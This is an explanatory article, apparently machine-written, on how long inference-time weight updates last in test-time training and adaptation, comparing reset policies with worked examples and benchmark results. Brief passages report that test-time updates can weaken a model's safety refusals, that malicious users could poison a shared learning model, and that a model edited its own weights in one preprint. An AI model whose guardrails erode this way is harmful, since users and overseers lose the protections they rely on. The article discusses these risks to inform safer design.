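# Reset, persistence and accumulation policies for parameters updated at inference time

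## What does a model change when it learns during use, and what decides how long the change lasts?

Most machine-learning models have fixed parameters once they are trained and released. In others, some parameters keep changing while the model runs, so each input affects how the model handles the next one. Depending on their field, researchers call this test-time training, test-time adaptation or continual learning. It can help an image classifier handle fog or sensor noise that was absent from its training images, and it can help a language model retain the contents of a very long document.

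The operator of a model that learns during use has to decide how long each change lasts and which users it affects. The operator can erase the change after every document, carry it into the next session, keep it in a small add-on for one user, or merge it into a model that everyone shares. Much of the research on these policies is in recent preprints on small models, and the results may not carry over to large ones.

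### One update, and how to undo it

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Learning means adjusting them. For that the developer needs a loss, a single number that measures how bad the model's output is on a given input. For a language model the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats and a probability of one quarter costs 1.39, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short way against its slope:

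W(t+1) = W(t) − η∇ℓ(x(t); W(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t, W(t) the weights at that step, ℓ the loss, ∇ℓ its gradient, and η the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. In ordinary training, the developer runs many of these steps and then stops. A model that learns during use keeps running them on its users' inputs. Those inputs rarely come with correct answers, so the loss usually has to be computed from the input itself, for example by predicting the next word and comparing it with the actual one, or from the model's own predictions.

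Undoing all this takes one assignment, which puts back the starting weights, the values from before any update:

W ← W0

To see what the reset does, suppose the model has one weight, W0 = 1, and a learning rate of η = 0.1. The first input has the loss (W − 3)², whose slope at 1 is −4, so the step moves the weight to 1.4. An unrelated second input has the loss W². Its loss is 1 if the weight is reset before it arrives, and 1.96 if the weight stays at 1.4. Without the reset, the first input makes the model worse at the second, though with other numbers it could just as well have helped.

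After T updates since the last reset, the weights are W(T) = W0 − η[∇ℓ(x(0); W(0)) + … + ∇ℓ(x(T−1); W(T−1))]. Accumulation refers to this sum. Each gradient depends on the weights left by earlier inputs, so subtracting one input's term doesn't cleanly remove its influence, because the later terms would have been different without it. A full reset avoids this problem by discarding the whole sum.

Few systems update every weight during use. The weights that a model updates from its input are called fast weights, and those that stay as training left them are called slow weights. An adapter is a small set of added weights that modifies a model whose other weights stay frozen. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter adds 65,536, or 0.4%. Transformer's *Teaching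 AI to learn* compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but can't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. An adapter's weights act as slow weights if a company trains them once and then leaves them fixed, and as fast weights if it keeps training them on a user's inputs. In the second case, the fast weights sit in a file that the operator can copy, swap or delete.

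Updating parameters during use is different from keeping information in the context window, the text that a language model can take into account at once. A model with entirely frozen weights can still use a fact from earlier in the conversation, because that text is still in the window.

### The same update with different lifetimes

The update formula does not specify when W returns to W0. Tent, an image-adaptation method (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), is a good example because people run it both with and without resets. Tent takes a trained classifier and unlabelled pictures. For each batch, it recomputes the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalise its internal signals. It then takes a gradient step on the scales and shifts applied after normalisation, which make up less than 1% of the weights. The loss is the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p log p over the classes,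 which is high when the predictions are uncertain and low when they are confident. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90/10 prediction 0.33. Lowering the entropy makes the model more confident, in the hope that it will also be right more often.

By default, Tent predicts before it updates, so each update first affects the next batch. An operator who reset the default version after every batch would discard each update before it affected any predictions, and would have to run the batch through the model a second time to benefit from it. Wang and colleagues let online adaptation continue for as long as data arrive. *Back to the Source* (2022) lists this online mode, in which updates persist from batch to batch, as the recommended setting for Tent, and distinguishes it from episodic methods, which treat every input in isolation.

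*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested Tent without resets on a stream of artificially corrupted images. Tent's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 74.37% at the first encounter to 76.37% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. A simpler method that recomputes only the normalisation statistics scored 72.46% both times. This suggests that Tent's gain came from what it had retained, although the gain for motion blur was only 0.15 points.

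*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the supervision horizon, meaning how much evidence goes into one update, from the persistence horizon, meaning how long the result stays. Under episodic persistence, the updated state lasts for a bounded unit of use and is then reset. Under continual persistence, it carries on across the stream of inputs, so later predictions can draw on earlier experience. The two horizons vary independently. A method may learn from a single picture and keep the result for months, or learn from a long series of interactions and then discard everything.

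The time between resets varies. MEMO adapts a whole classifier to altered copies of one image and commonly restores the starting weights after each input. Test-time training layers in language models keep their updates until the end of the sequence. The survey describes Tent as a method whose state the operator may reset or retain. According to Niu and colleagues, short intervals between resets keep errors from spreading, while long ones reuse more experience but depend on the inputs having something in common.

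### Four choices that define a policy

Describing a policy requires saying who uses the state as well as when it resets. A memory that never resets but is used by only one person can drift a long way without affecting anyone else. When ten thousand people share a memory that resets every night, one user's inputs can still alter another user's answers during the day.

The operator also decides whether to keep every update or filter them. EATA, a descendant of Tent, skips samples that look unreliable or redundant. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities in which the filtering happens at the end of the session. A model edited some of its own weights directly, without gradient training, tested the result on mathematics problems, and either submitted the edit or withdrew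 it. Eight reported sessions produced three submissions and five withdrawals.

That experiment also illustrates the fourth choice, what a reset returns to. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate across sessions. If each session had begun from the last accepted edit, a reset would have undone the latest attempt but kept all the earlier accepted edits. People call both operations a reset or a rollback, but only a return to the original weights removes every accumulated change.

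A reset may also reach only part of the system. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) propose that a model periodically stop taking input and distil its short-term memories into long-term parameters. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the temporary parameters in this design reset after the transfer. Checking only those parameters would therefore miss the content kept in the long-term ones. *MMLA* (Zou and Donz, 2026) goes furthest in separating what is temporary from what persists, giving the slow base parameters, a short-lived numerical state and a persistent memory each its own lifetime and reset. The paper mainly specifies the architecture and reports no established benefit from the complete system.

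The four policies compared here answer the questions as follows. Real systems can mix them.

| Policy | When does a reset happen? | Who is served? | Which updates are kept? | What does a reset return to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset per sequence | At the end of every sequence | Whoever supplied the sequence | None beyond the sequence | The starting weights |
| Memory carried across sessions | Not between sessions; only on a schedule or on request | Usually one user or one stream | The memory module's state as the session left it, sometimes after filtering | The module's starting weights, or a saved earlier state |
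| Adapter per user | When the user or operator deletes or restores the adapter | One user | Updates learned from that user's data | The shared model without the user's changes |
| Updates pooled across users | Rarely, as a rollback of the shared model | Everyone who uses the shared model | Those that the operator selects and merges | An earlier version of the shared model |

The second and third rows differ mainly in mechanism. A memory module is built into the network and updates as it processes input, whereas an adapter is added to a finished model and usually changes in separate training runs. The start-up Trajectory offers a commercial service that pools learning in roughly this way. According to Inc. Russia, it lets companies connect an open model to their working applications, collects data on the model's performance, and automatically retrains the model on that data. If a company's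 staff all use the resulting model, what it learned from one of them reaches the rest.

Comparing policies requires a test of whether a change has lasted, and that test must use later inputs unrelated to the ones that caused the change. A change is transient if its effect on unrelated inputs is gone once the reset boundary has passed, and lasting if the effect still shows in later sessions or with other users. Inspecting the weights is not enough, because they may differ from W0 in the seventh decimal place with no visible effect. Nor is testing the model on the same topic, because a model that is good at contracts today may simply have a contract in its context window. Suppose someone spends an afternoon having a model edit legal prose and asks it for a soup recipe the next morning. The change was transient if the recipe is written as it would have been without the legal editing. If the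 recipe comes out in numbered clauses instead, the change has lasted, provided no saved note about the user's preferences explains the style.

### Whether learning belongs in the weights

Developers want lasting change so that models can learn on the job. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* makes the case for this. Laboratories spend perhaps 30 to 50% of their computing power on serving users, but that use does little to improve the model, even though deployment is the only place it encounters the mistakes and local knowledge that matter in real work. Many skills, such as building a business or winning an election, also have no simulator in which a model could practise thousands of times.

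The essay argues that compressing experience into weights keeps its size bounded and helps the model generalise, while stored context grows with everything the model takes in. It also presents the opposing view that if the context window could hold six months of experience, which is how long employees often need before they are worth their salary, nobody would have to write anything back into the weights. The writer Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers the inability to learn during use a serious bottleneck. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the problem less difficult than it seems.

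Written notes offer a middle option, with some evidence to support it. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which Claude played the video game Pokémon Red and kept files of notes. One note put a building on the wrong side of a mountain. In the run that relied on this note, Claude fell off the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. After an idle-time review, in which it checked its notes against the log and corrected the entry, Claude reached the city in just under two thousand steps. The text file thus changed Claude's behaviour across sessions. However, a location is easy to write down, and the experiment doesn't show how well notes can convey a skill that is harder to describe.

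Frozen weights also have advantages. Training on new material can overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, if every user's feedback changed a shared model, malicious users could easily teach it racism, and well-meaning users would probably gradually undo its original training.

In late 2026 the widely used assistants still appear to keep their weights frozen between releases and store memories as text. Transformer describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model consults. TGRT Haber's *Yapay zekâda yeni dönem*, covering Google's work in the autumn, likewise reports that most of what users tell ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude never joins the model's permanent knowledge, some goes into a memory for that user, and lasting learning requires retraining. In November, Search Engine Journal also assumed that weights would stay frozen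 unless Google shipped its design.

The vendors' documents are consistent with this account but do not quite confirm it. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories and a summary that users can read, correct and delete, and does not mention changing weights for a user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the background process that writes the summary is called dreaming. Anthropic's note-correcting and a stage of Google's method are also called dreaming, but only Google's version changes weights.

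Conversations can still change the weights, but more slowly. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. It does not do so by default for business and education workspaces. Niu and colleagues would not count this as learning during use, because the model improves only through a separate training run. The improvement comes in a later release and reaches people who had no part in the original conversations.

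## What does a reset at the end of each sequence guarantee?

The strictest of the four policies discards every update when the current text ends. It suits designs that use the updates only to keep track of a single long text.

### A layer whose memory is a small model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from a record of the earlier ones. A standard transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every past token, and its attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones. The record and the work per token both grow with the text. A recurrent network instead updates a fixed-size record, called the hidden state, at every token, which uses less memory and computation but loses detail.

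Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, turned the hidden state into a small model with weights of its own. They call the result a test-time training (TTT) layer. Its fast weights W belong to a function f, which is either a single matrix or a two-layer network. For each token, the layer goes through four steps:

1. It multiplies the token's vector by three matrices, which stay fixed after training, to obtain a key k, a value v and a query q.
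2. It computes the loss ‖f(k; W) − v‖², the squared distance between the value and what f currently predicts from the key.
3. It takes one gradient step on W to reduce that loss.
4. It outputs f(q; W), using the weights it has just updated.

Training such a network involves two nested loops. The inner loop takes gradient steps on W, during both training and use. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the slow weights, including the three matrices, to improve the whole network's next-token predictions. Sun and colleagues also learn the starting weights W0 in the outer loop. Every sequence starts from the same W0, whereas W1, W2 and so on differ between sequences. In a model of 125 million parameters, learning W0 instead of setting it to zero slightly worsened perplexity (the exponential of the loss), from 15.23 to 15.27. They kept the learned W0 because training with their later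 improvements was unstable without it.

Taking the steps one at a time wastes parallel hardware, so the layer computes gradients for 16 tokens at once. It computes them all at the weights left by the previous group, and the first group of any sequence uses W0. In tests on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, predictions kept improving over 32,000 tokens of text, while those of Mamba, a recurrent network, stopped improving after about 16,000.

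Returning W to W0 is the counterpart of starting a new conversation with an empty attention record, because TTT layers are closely related to attention. Sun and colleagues proved that a TTT layer with a linear f, zero starting weights, a learning rate of one half and every gradient taken at W0 produces exactly the same output as linear attention, an older recurrent layer. If the small model is replaced by a learner that stores its examples, the layer becomes standard attention. An introduction to the subject from NVIDIA disputes the common description of these layers as memorising key-value pairs for later retrieval. A reset works the same way whether or not that description is right, because it discards the state whatever the state encodes.

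### Three larger designs and their reset rules

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the key-value task. Their method, TTT-E2E, computes a single loss at the end of the network, the next-token loss that the model was built to minimize. The fast weights are in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token separately, in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens, and a gradient step updates these MLPs after every 1,000 tokens. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays frozen, so the updates can't overwrite everything the model learned in training.

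TTT-E2E obtains W0 by meta-learning, which here means training the starting point for the learning that will follow. Ordinary training would choose a W0 that predicts well as it stands. Tandon and colleagues instead minimise the loss of the weights that will actually be in force at each token:

L(W0) = (1/T) [ℓ(1; W(0)) + ℓ(2; W(1)) + … + ℓ(T; W(T−1))]

Here ℓ(t; W) is the loss on token t with weights W. Every W(t) in the sum is produced by gradient steps from W0, so the outer loop has to differentiate through those steps and compute gradients of gradients. In a toy network without attention, updates helped only a little when W0 came from ordinary training, but with a meta-learned W0 the network predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

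The reset rule appears in a footnote about training data. When developers pack several documents into one training sequence, the updated MLPs have to return to W0 at each document boundary. Resetting within a sequence slowed training on the group's infrastructure, so the group discarded all documents shorter than 8,000 tokens. Training therefore prepared W0 to be the starting point for a new document.

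With 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E benefited from context up to 128,000 tokens long much as full attention does, and processed text of that length 2.7 times faster. But it was poor at exact recall, retrieving a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

In *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), large-chunk TTT (LaCT) takes fewer, larger steps, updating after each chunk of 2,048 to one million tokens with the summed gradients of its tokens. LaCT used up to 70% of a graphics processor's capacity, whereas earlier TTT layers often used less than 5%. Repeated additions can make fast weights explode or lose their contents, so LaCT rescales them after each update. In its language models, the layer applies its old weights to each chunk before learning from it, so a token cannot influence its own prediction.

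Zhang and colleagues don't state a reset rule, but their code starts each sequence from a learned set of initial fast weights. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which builds on LaCT, states explicitly that fast weights return to their learned initial values between sequences. In this version, all layers of the network share one fast-weight memory, and the reset applies to the whole memory.

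Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, wanted a method that works on models that already exist. The usual MLP in a language model has three matrices. In-Place TTT freezes two of them and uses the last, the output projection, as the fast weight. W0 is then simply the matrix from the released model, as *Select-TTT* (2026), a follow-up, also specifies. After each chunk of 512 or 1,024 tokens, the method adds a term to the matrix:

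W ← W + η V̂ᵀZ

Z holds the matrix's inputs, and V̂ holds targets built from later tokens in the same chunk. The matrix returns to its pre-trained state at document boundaries "to prevent context leakage across independent sequences".

Studies disagree on how much In-Place TTT helps. Feng and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same extra training with and without it. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, it raised accuracy at 64,000 tokens from 74.3% to 78.7%. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, matched the data, computing power and chunk size, and found that In-Place TTT did not improve on the released models, while their own variant gained 2.9 to 4.1 points on four models. They used the released models as their baseline, rather than a model given the same extra training as Feng and colleagues did, and they were testing a rival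 to their own method. Both groups restore the original matrix, Feng and colleagues at document boundaries and Ouyang and colleagues after each sample.

### What a missing reset leaves behind

An example with a single weight w shows the effect. The weight starts at 0, the loss is ½(w − v)², and the learning rate η is 0.5. The slope is w − v, so each token moves w halfway towards v. Three tokens with v = 1 move w to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The next sequence has v = −1 for every token.

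| Second sequence | w with a reset | w without a reset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| After one token | −0.5 | −0.063 | 0.438 |
| After two tokens | −0.75 | −0.531 | 0.219 |
| After three tokens | −0.875 | −0.766 | 0.109 |

Each token that overwrites the trace of the first sequence halves it. After ten such tokens the trace would be below 0.001, so a reset might seem to matter little in a long text.

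That conclusion only holds for weights that the new sequence overwrites. If the second sequence never changed w, the trace would remain at 0.875 indefinitely. Some directions in a real layer's weights behave this way. For a linear f, the gradient is 2(Wk − v)kᵀ, which changes W only along the direction of the current key. If the first sequence stored something under one key and all later keys were orthogonal to it, the layer would return the same output for the old key after any number of new tokens. Real keys overlap to varying degrees, so the old content would fade unevenly, and slowest where the new text has least in common with the old.

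A design also depends more on its reset when its update has no error term to correct earlier mistakes. The In-Place TTT update has none, because its loss measures only how well output and target line up. The one-weight equivalent is the loss −wv, whose step is w ← w + 0.5v. Starting from w = 0, three tokens with v = 1 take w to 1.5, and three with v = −1 bring it back to 0. A reset between the two groups would have left w at −1.5. The difference stays at 1.5 throughout the second group because each step adds a new term without replacing the old ones.

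A missed reset could still do harm even though TTT-E2E recalls pass-keys poorly. In the single-author preprint *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) took released models without any special training and applied one gradient step per 128 tokens to the MLP output matrices in the last quarter of the network. The updates lowered the loss on all 98 books in one test, by an average of 0.216 nats per token. On eight benchmarks, however, they recovered none of the accuracy that the model lost when it could attend to only the last part of a document. Saka concludes that the weights had absorbed style and vocabulary rather than retrievable facts. If such updates were not reset, they could affect the next user's answers even though nobody could extract a sentence of the earlier text from them.

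### The guarantee and its conditions

Cai and colleagues write the model's entire changing state as S and the chunk of text that it processes at step c as C(c). With θ for the slow weights, each step has the form

S(c) = F(S(c−1), C(c); θ)

If S(0) is the same for every sequence, repeated substitution gives an S(c) that depends only on θ, S(0) and the chunks C(1) to C(c). A reset at the end of each sequence therefore guarantees that **the output depends only on the slow weights, the starting weights and the current sequence.** If the model picks its words partly at random, the guarantee covers the probabilities. Suppose one customer spends an hour feeding a model nonsense and another customer then opens a new session. The second customer's answers have the same probabilities as if the first had never used the model. This holds however far the weights moved in that hour, and whether or not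 the first customer was trying to do damage.

The state S contains more than the fast weights. Sun and colleagues counted everything the inner learner stores, including its optimiser's state, as part of the hidden state. Cai and colleagues list the components as fast weights, master accumulators, optimiser buffers and attention caches. An operator who resets only the fast weights does not get the guarantee that comes from resetting all of S.

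Momentum, for example, requires an optimiser buffer, because each new step repeats a fraction of the previous one. LaCT's language models use momentum, and *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the buffer they maintain from chunk to chunk. Suppose the optimiser in the one-weight example, with its original loss, repeats half of its last step. Three tokens with v = 1 then take w to 1.25, and the last step is +0.25. The operator resets w to 0 but forgets to clear the buffer. The first token of the next sequence, with v = −1, would alone move w by −0.5, but the leftover momentum adds 0.125, so w ends up at −0.375. A user who never saw the earlier text therefore gets a model slightly changed by it. Saka's recipe uses no momentum, so it has no such buffer to clear.

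Many models store weights in 16 bits, and Saka found that updates of about one part in ten thousand were lost to rounding at that precision. The recipe therefore keeps a 32-bit copy of the fast weights, called a master accumulator, and applies the updates there. A reset has to restore that copy as well. If the software restored only the 16-bit weights and then refreshed them from the 32-bit copy at the next update, the old state would return.

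Running statistics also need to be reset at the end of each sequence. If a method normalises its signals with a moving average across inputs, that average retains information from earlier inputs. The same is true of the running mean of past losses in a filter that compares each loss with that mean to decide which updates to accept.

Attention caches hold the keys and values of past tokens, so a model whose weights are back at W0 can still look up the previous text if its cache is still full. Another problem can arise when a server saves the cache for a common opening, such as a company's standard instructions, and reuses it for many requests. In the blocks above a fast weight, keys and values depend on that weight, so a cache computed halfway through someone's session contains information from that session. Reuse is safe only if the run that produced the cache started from W0. Ouyang and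 colleagues deliberately use an old cache with new weights. They process the prompt with the original weights, write the update, and generate the answer with the new weights while keeping the cache from the prompt.

The operator also has to separate sequences that run at the same time. Servers process many requests together, and if two requests wrote to the same fast weights, a reset at the end would not stop one from affecting the other. LaCT's code copies the initial weights for each sequence in a batch. For models that adapt existing matrices, these copies can take a lot of memory. Saka's recipe makes 453 million weights of an 8-billion-parameter model writable. At 32 bits per weight, that takes about 1.8 gigabytes for each simultaneous user.

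### Text that outlives the weights

Even after all of this is cleared, earlier text can come back if someone has kept it. When an assistant inserts its saved notes about a user into a prompt, the notes become part of the current sequence, so the guarantee still holds but doesn't cover them. A stored transcript can also be used to recover the fast weights themselves. They are determined by W0 and the text, so anyone who runs the transcript through the model again from W0 gets the same fast weights. Deleting the weights therefore doesn't delete the information if the operator keeps the conversation.

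A reset cannot stop logged conversations from influencing later versions of a model. The guarantee treats θ and W0 as constants, but they are constant only until the next round of training. If a developer trains the next version on logged conversations, as OpenAI may do with personal accounts that have the relevant setting on, those conversations help shape the slow weights. In TTT-E2E or LaCT, W0 is also learned in the same training run, so a logged conversation could change the values to which later resets return. Whether a service forgets therefore depends on its data retention as well as its reset rule.

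### When one sequence lasts for days

The discussion so far assumes that sequences end, but a sequence may have no fixed endpoint. In LaCT's image experiments, the network updates its fast weights on up to 128 photographs of a scene, then renders views from new angles with the weights held fixed. The state lasts for as long as someone wants pictures of that scene.

Agents may run even longer before a reset. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, often without supervision, and its whole run may count as one sequence. With TTT-E2E's settings, an agent processing 50 tokens a second would take a gradient step every 20 seconds, or 4,320 a day. The longest texts in Tandon and colleagues' experiments, at 128,000 tokens, involved about 128 steps, so their results don't establish how the weights would behave after a week. TTT-E2E also updates on generated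 text once it fills a batch, so many of the updates would use the agent's own output, which is a separate source of damage.

The guarantee holds but is of little use for an agent that runs for a long time on a single sequence. If one agent answers questions in a shared company channel for a month, every employee who writes to it contributes to the same sequence, and no reset occurs between the first person's messages and the answers to the last person. The operator can start a new sequence for each request, which discards what the agent has learned, or insert resets within the sequence.

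### Behaviour before the reset

A reset protects the next sequence from a harmful update, but not the current one. In several of Saka's experiments, updates made a model worse while they were in force, with no attacker involved. At the learning rate that suited ordinary transformers, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters got worse on all 12 books tested, by 0.02 to 0.08 nats. Three quarters of its attention blocks already maintain a recurrent state, so the gradient step may have little to add. At the same rate and with no limit on step size, a model that generates text by filling in masked words had its loss rise from 9.3 to 41.6 on the first book. Lowering the rate and capping the step size fixed the problem.

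The largest loss of ability came from writing particular facts into the weights. Saka trained a model on sentences that stated the facts, using the same next-token objective. The model then recalled only 30% of the facts in a chat, compared with 80% when they were in its context. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 36 to 38 percentage points, and the drop was about as large at every dose tried. The training objective explains much of this drop, since the score did not change when Saka instead trained the model to behave as it would with a conclusion in its prompt.

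*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that updates can weaken a model's refusals while they are in force, even if the operator discards them after each answer. Safety tests on the starting weights therefore don't show how the model behaves halfway through a document, and a developer who relies on them would have to repeat them on updated weights. Returning to W0 also doesn't undo actions an agent has already taken under the altered weights, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

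## What happens without a reset, and how often should one come?

A camera on a car or a production line produces a continuous stream of images, so a rule that resets parameters at the end of each sequence never takes effect. The operator has to choose another time to reset or let the updates accumulate. Researchers have tracked the consequences longest in image classifiers, where they can score every prediction using correct labels withheld from the model.

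### How confident guesses lead to collapse

Tent lowers the entropy of a classifier's predictions, and Wang and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions are generally more accurate. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the normalisation statistics alone. But tests on ImageNet-C usually reset the model to its starting weights before each new kind and severity of damage, so they can't measure the effects that accumulate without a reset.

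The entropy loss falls as the model becomes more confident, whether or not its answer is right. With two classes, let z be the score in favour of class A, so that A has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z p(1 − p), so a gradient descent step raises z when z is positive and lowers it when z is negative. Each update therefore raises the probability of the class that is already more likely. A model could minimise its entropy by giving every picture the same label with full confidence. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent such solutions by computing the loss over a whole batch and changing only scales and shifts that all the pictures share.

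Sharing weights doesn't always work, as an invented example shows. A model sees two pictures, one from class A and one from class B, and can change only a shift b that it adds to both scores. The pictures are clear, with scores of 2 and −2, and earlier updates have left b at 0.2. One picture then pushes b up by 0.198 and the other pushes it down by 0.219 (before multiplying by the learning rate), so b drifts back towards zero. With blurrier pictures, whose scores are 1 and −1, the pushes are 0.213 up and 0.171 down, so the same initial shift grows. Once b passes 1, the model assigns both pictures to class A, both push b up, and nothing in the loss brings it back.

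Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, analysed a slightly larger toy network, with one normalisation layer and one linear layer. Depending on the noise in the data, the network either adapted and stayed accurate or adapted at first and then collapsed. The analysis also predicted that the weights would keep growing, and they did in a real network. The steep growth came only after accuracy had collapsed, so monitoring the size of the weights would warn an operator too late.

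Press and colleagues define collapse as the point when a model's accuracy falls below that of the same model left unadapted. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) uses the term for the behaviour that causes this drop, in which the model assigns all its inputs to a few classes. Lim and colleagues tracked ten classes in a hard stream where every class appeared equally often. Without resets, the model's predictions were varied at first, then narrowed abruptly until it assigned no images to any of the ten.

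### Runs of 7.5 million pictures

Press and colleagues built a benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), to show what happens over long periods. Every picture has two kinds of damage, such as motion blur and noise. One fades in small steps while the other grows, then a new kind replaces the faded one. The group first measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on each combination, then chose sequences that would keep its accuracy roughly constant, at 34% on the easy level, 17% on the medium level and 2% on the hard level. Three orderings of the damage types and three speeds of change give nine runs per level. Each run has 7.5 million pictures, or about 117,000 updates at 64 pictures per update.

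The group compared published methods with its own baseline, also called RDumb, which restores the starting weights every 1,000 updates. Between resets it adapts with ETA, a variant of Tent that filters samples as EATA does but lacks EATA's penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The table gives the mean accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent, including on an older benchmark of 750,000 images.

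| Method | Older benchmark | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Normalisation statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Two comparisons on the medium level isolate the effect of accumulation. Recomputing the normalisation statistics alone gave 27.9% accuracy, while Tent, which also updates the scales and shifts, scored 1.4%, so its accumulated updates lowered accuracy by 26.5 points. RDumb uses the same loss as ETA but adds resets, which raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%.

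The older benchmark would have led an operator to choose badly, because it ends before either ETA or CoTTA collapses. It runs through the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence at full severity, which takes about 11,700 updates at 64 images per update. ETA came out almost 26 points ahead of the unadapted model with no sign of trouble, and CoTTA was declining but still came out ahead. The benchmark's difficulty also varies greatly between corruptions, so accuracy rises and falls anyway and a slow decline is hard to see.

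As described earlier, Tent gained from keeping its updates when a kind of noise recurred. That gain is compatible with these results because it appeared after 160 batches with other kinds of damage, and CCC runs last several hundred times as long.

EATA was the only published gradient-based method in the comparison that did not collapse on a ResNet-50, but it did collapse on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them by attention. On the medium level, EATA scored 38.5% with this network, against 42.0% for the unadapted transformer and 50.2% for RDumb. Raising the weight of EATA's penalty did not stabilise it. This collapse also did not appear on the older benchmark, where EATA scored 44.4% and the unadapted transformer 40.1%.

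### Choosing the interval

A reset discards what the model has gained along with its errors, so it can come too early as well as too late. Suppose, as an invented example, that k updates after a reset a model is better than its unadapted version by

g(k) = 10(1 − e^(−k/100)) − 0.005k

percentage points. The first term is the benefit of adapting, which approaches 10 points within a few hundred updates. The second is accumulated damage, at half a point per 100 updates. The gain peaks at 8.0 points after 300 updates and is back to zero after 2,000. An operator who resets every T updates gets the average of this curve from 0 to T:

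A(T) = 10 − (1,000/T)(1 − e^(−T/100)) − 0.0025T

With T = 100, the average gain is only 3.4 points, because the model spends most of its time recovering from the last reset. The average gain peaks at 6.8 points near T = 630 and is still 6.5 at T = 1,000. At T = 5,000 it is −2.7, so the operator would do better not to adapt.

The best reset interval is about twice the time the gain takes to peak. Resetting at the peak would be too early, because the gain would return to zero while it was still above its average. The reset should come when the current gain has fallen to the average over the whole interval, which happens at 630 updates, when both are 6.8 points. For curves of this shape, the best interval is roughly √(2Gτ/d), where G is the maximum benefit, τ is the climbing time and d is the damage per update. If damage built up four times as fast, the best interval would be about half as long.

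Press and colleagues found a similar curve when they tried six intervals on four kinds of damage reserved for tuning:

| Updates between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

Resetting too often reduced accuracy much more than resetting somewhat too rarely. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had risen, so each reset caused only a brief dip. The sweep tested intervals only up to 2,000 updates, so it doesn't show where longer intervals start to do serious harm. An interval of 1,000 updates isn't a general recommendation, because how quickly accuracy rises and then declines depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the stream. An operator would have to measure both rates again for a language model.

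### Restoring a little at a time

A full reset causes a sudden drop in accuracy, which several methods try to avoid by pulling the model back gradually toward its starting weights. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA, which restores a small random fraction of the weights to their starting values after each update (0.1% in the version that Press and colleagues tested). CoTTA also learns from predictions averaged over several versions of the weights and of the image, which are often more accurate than a single prediction.

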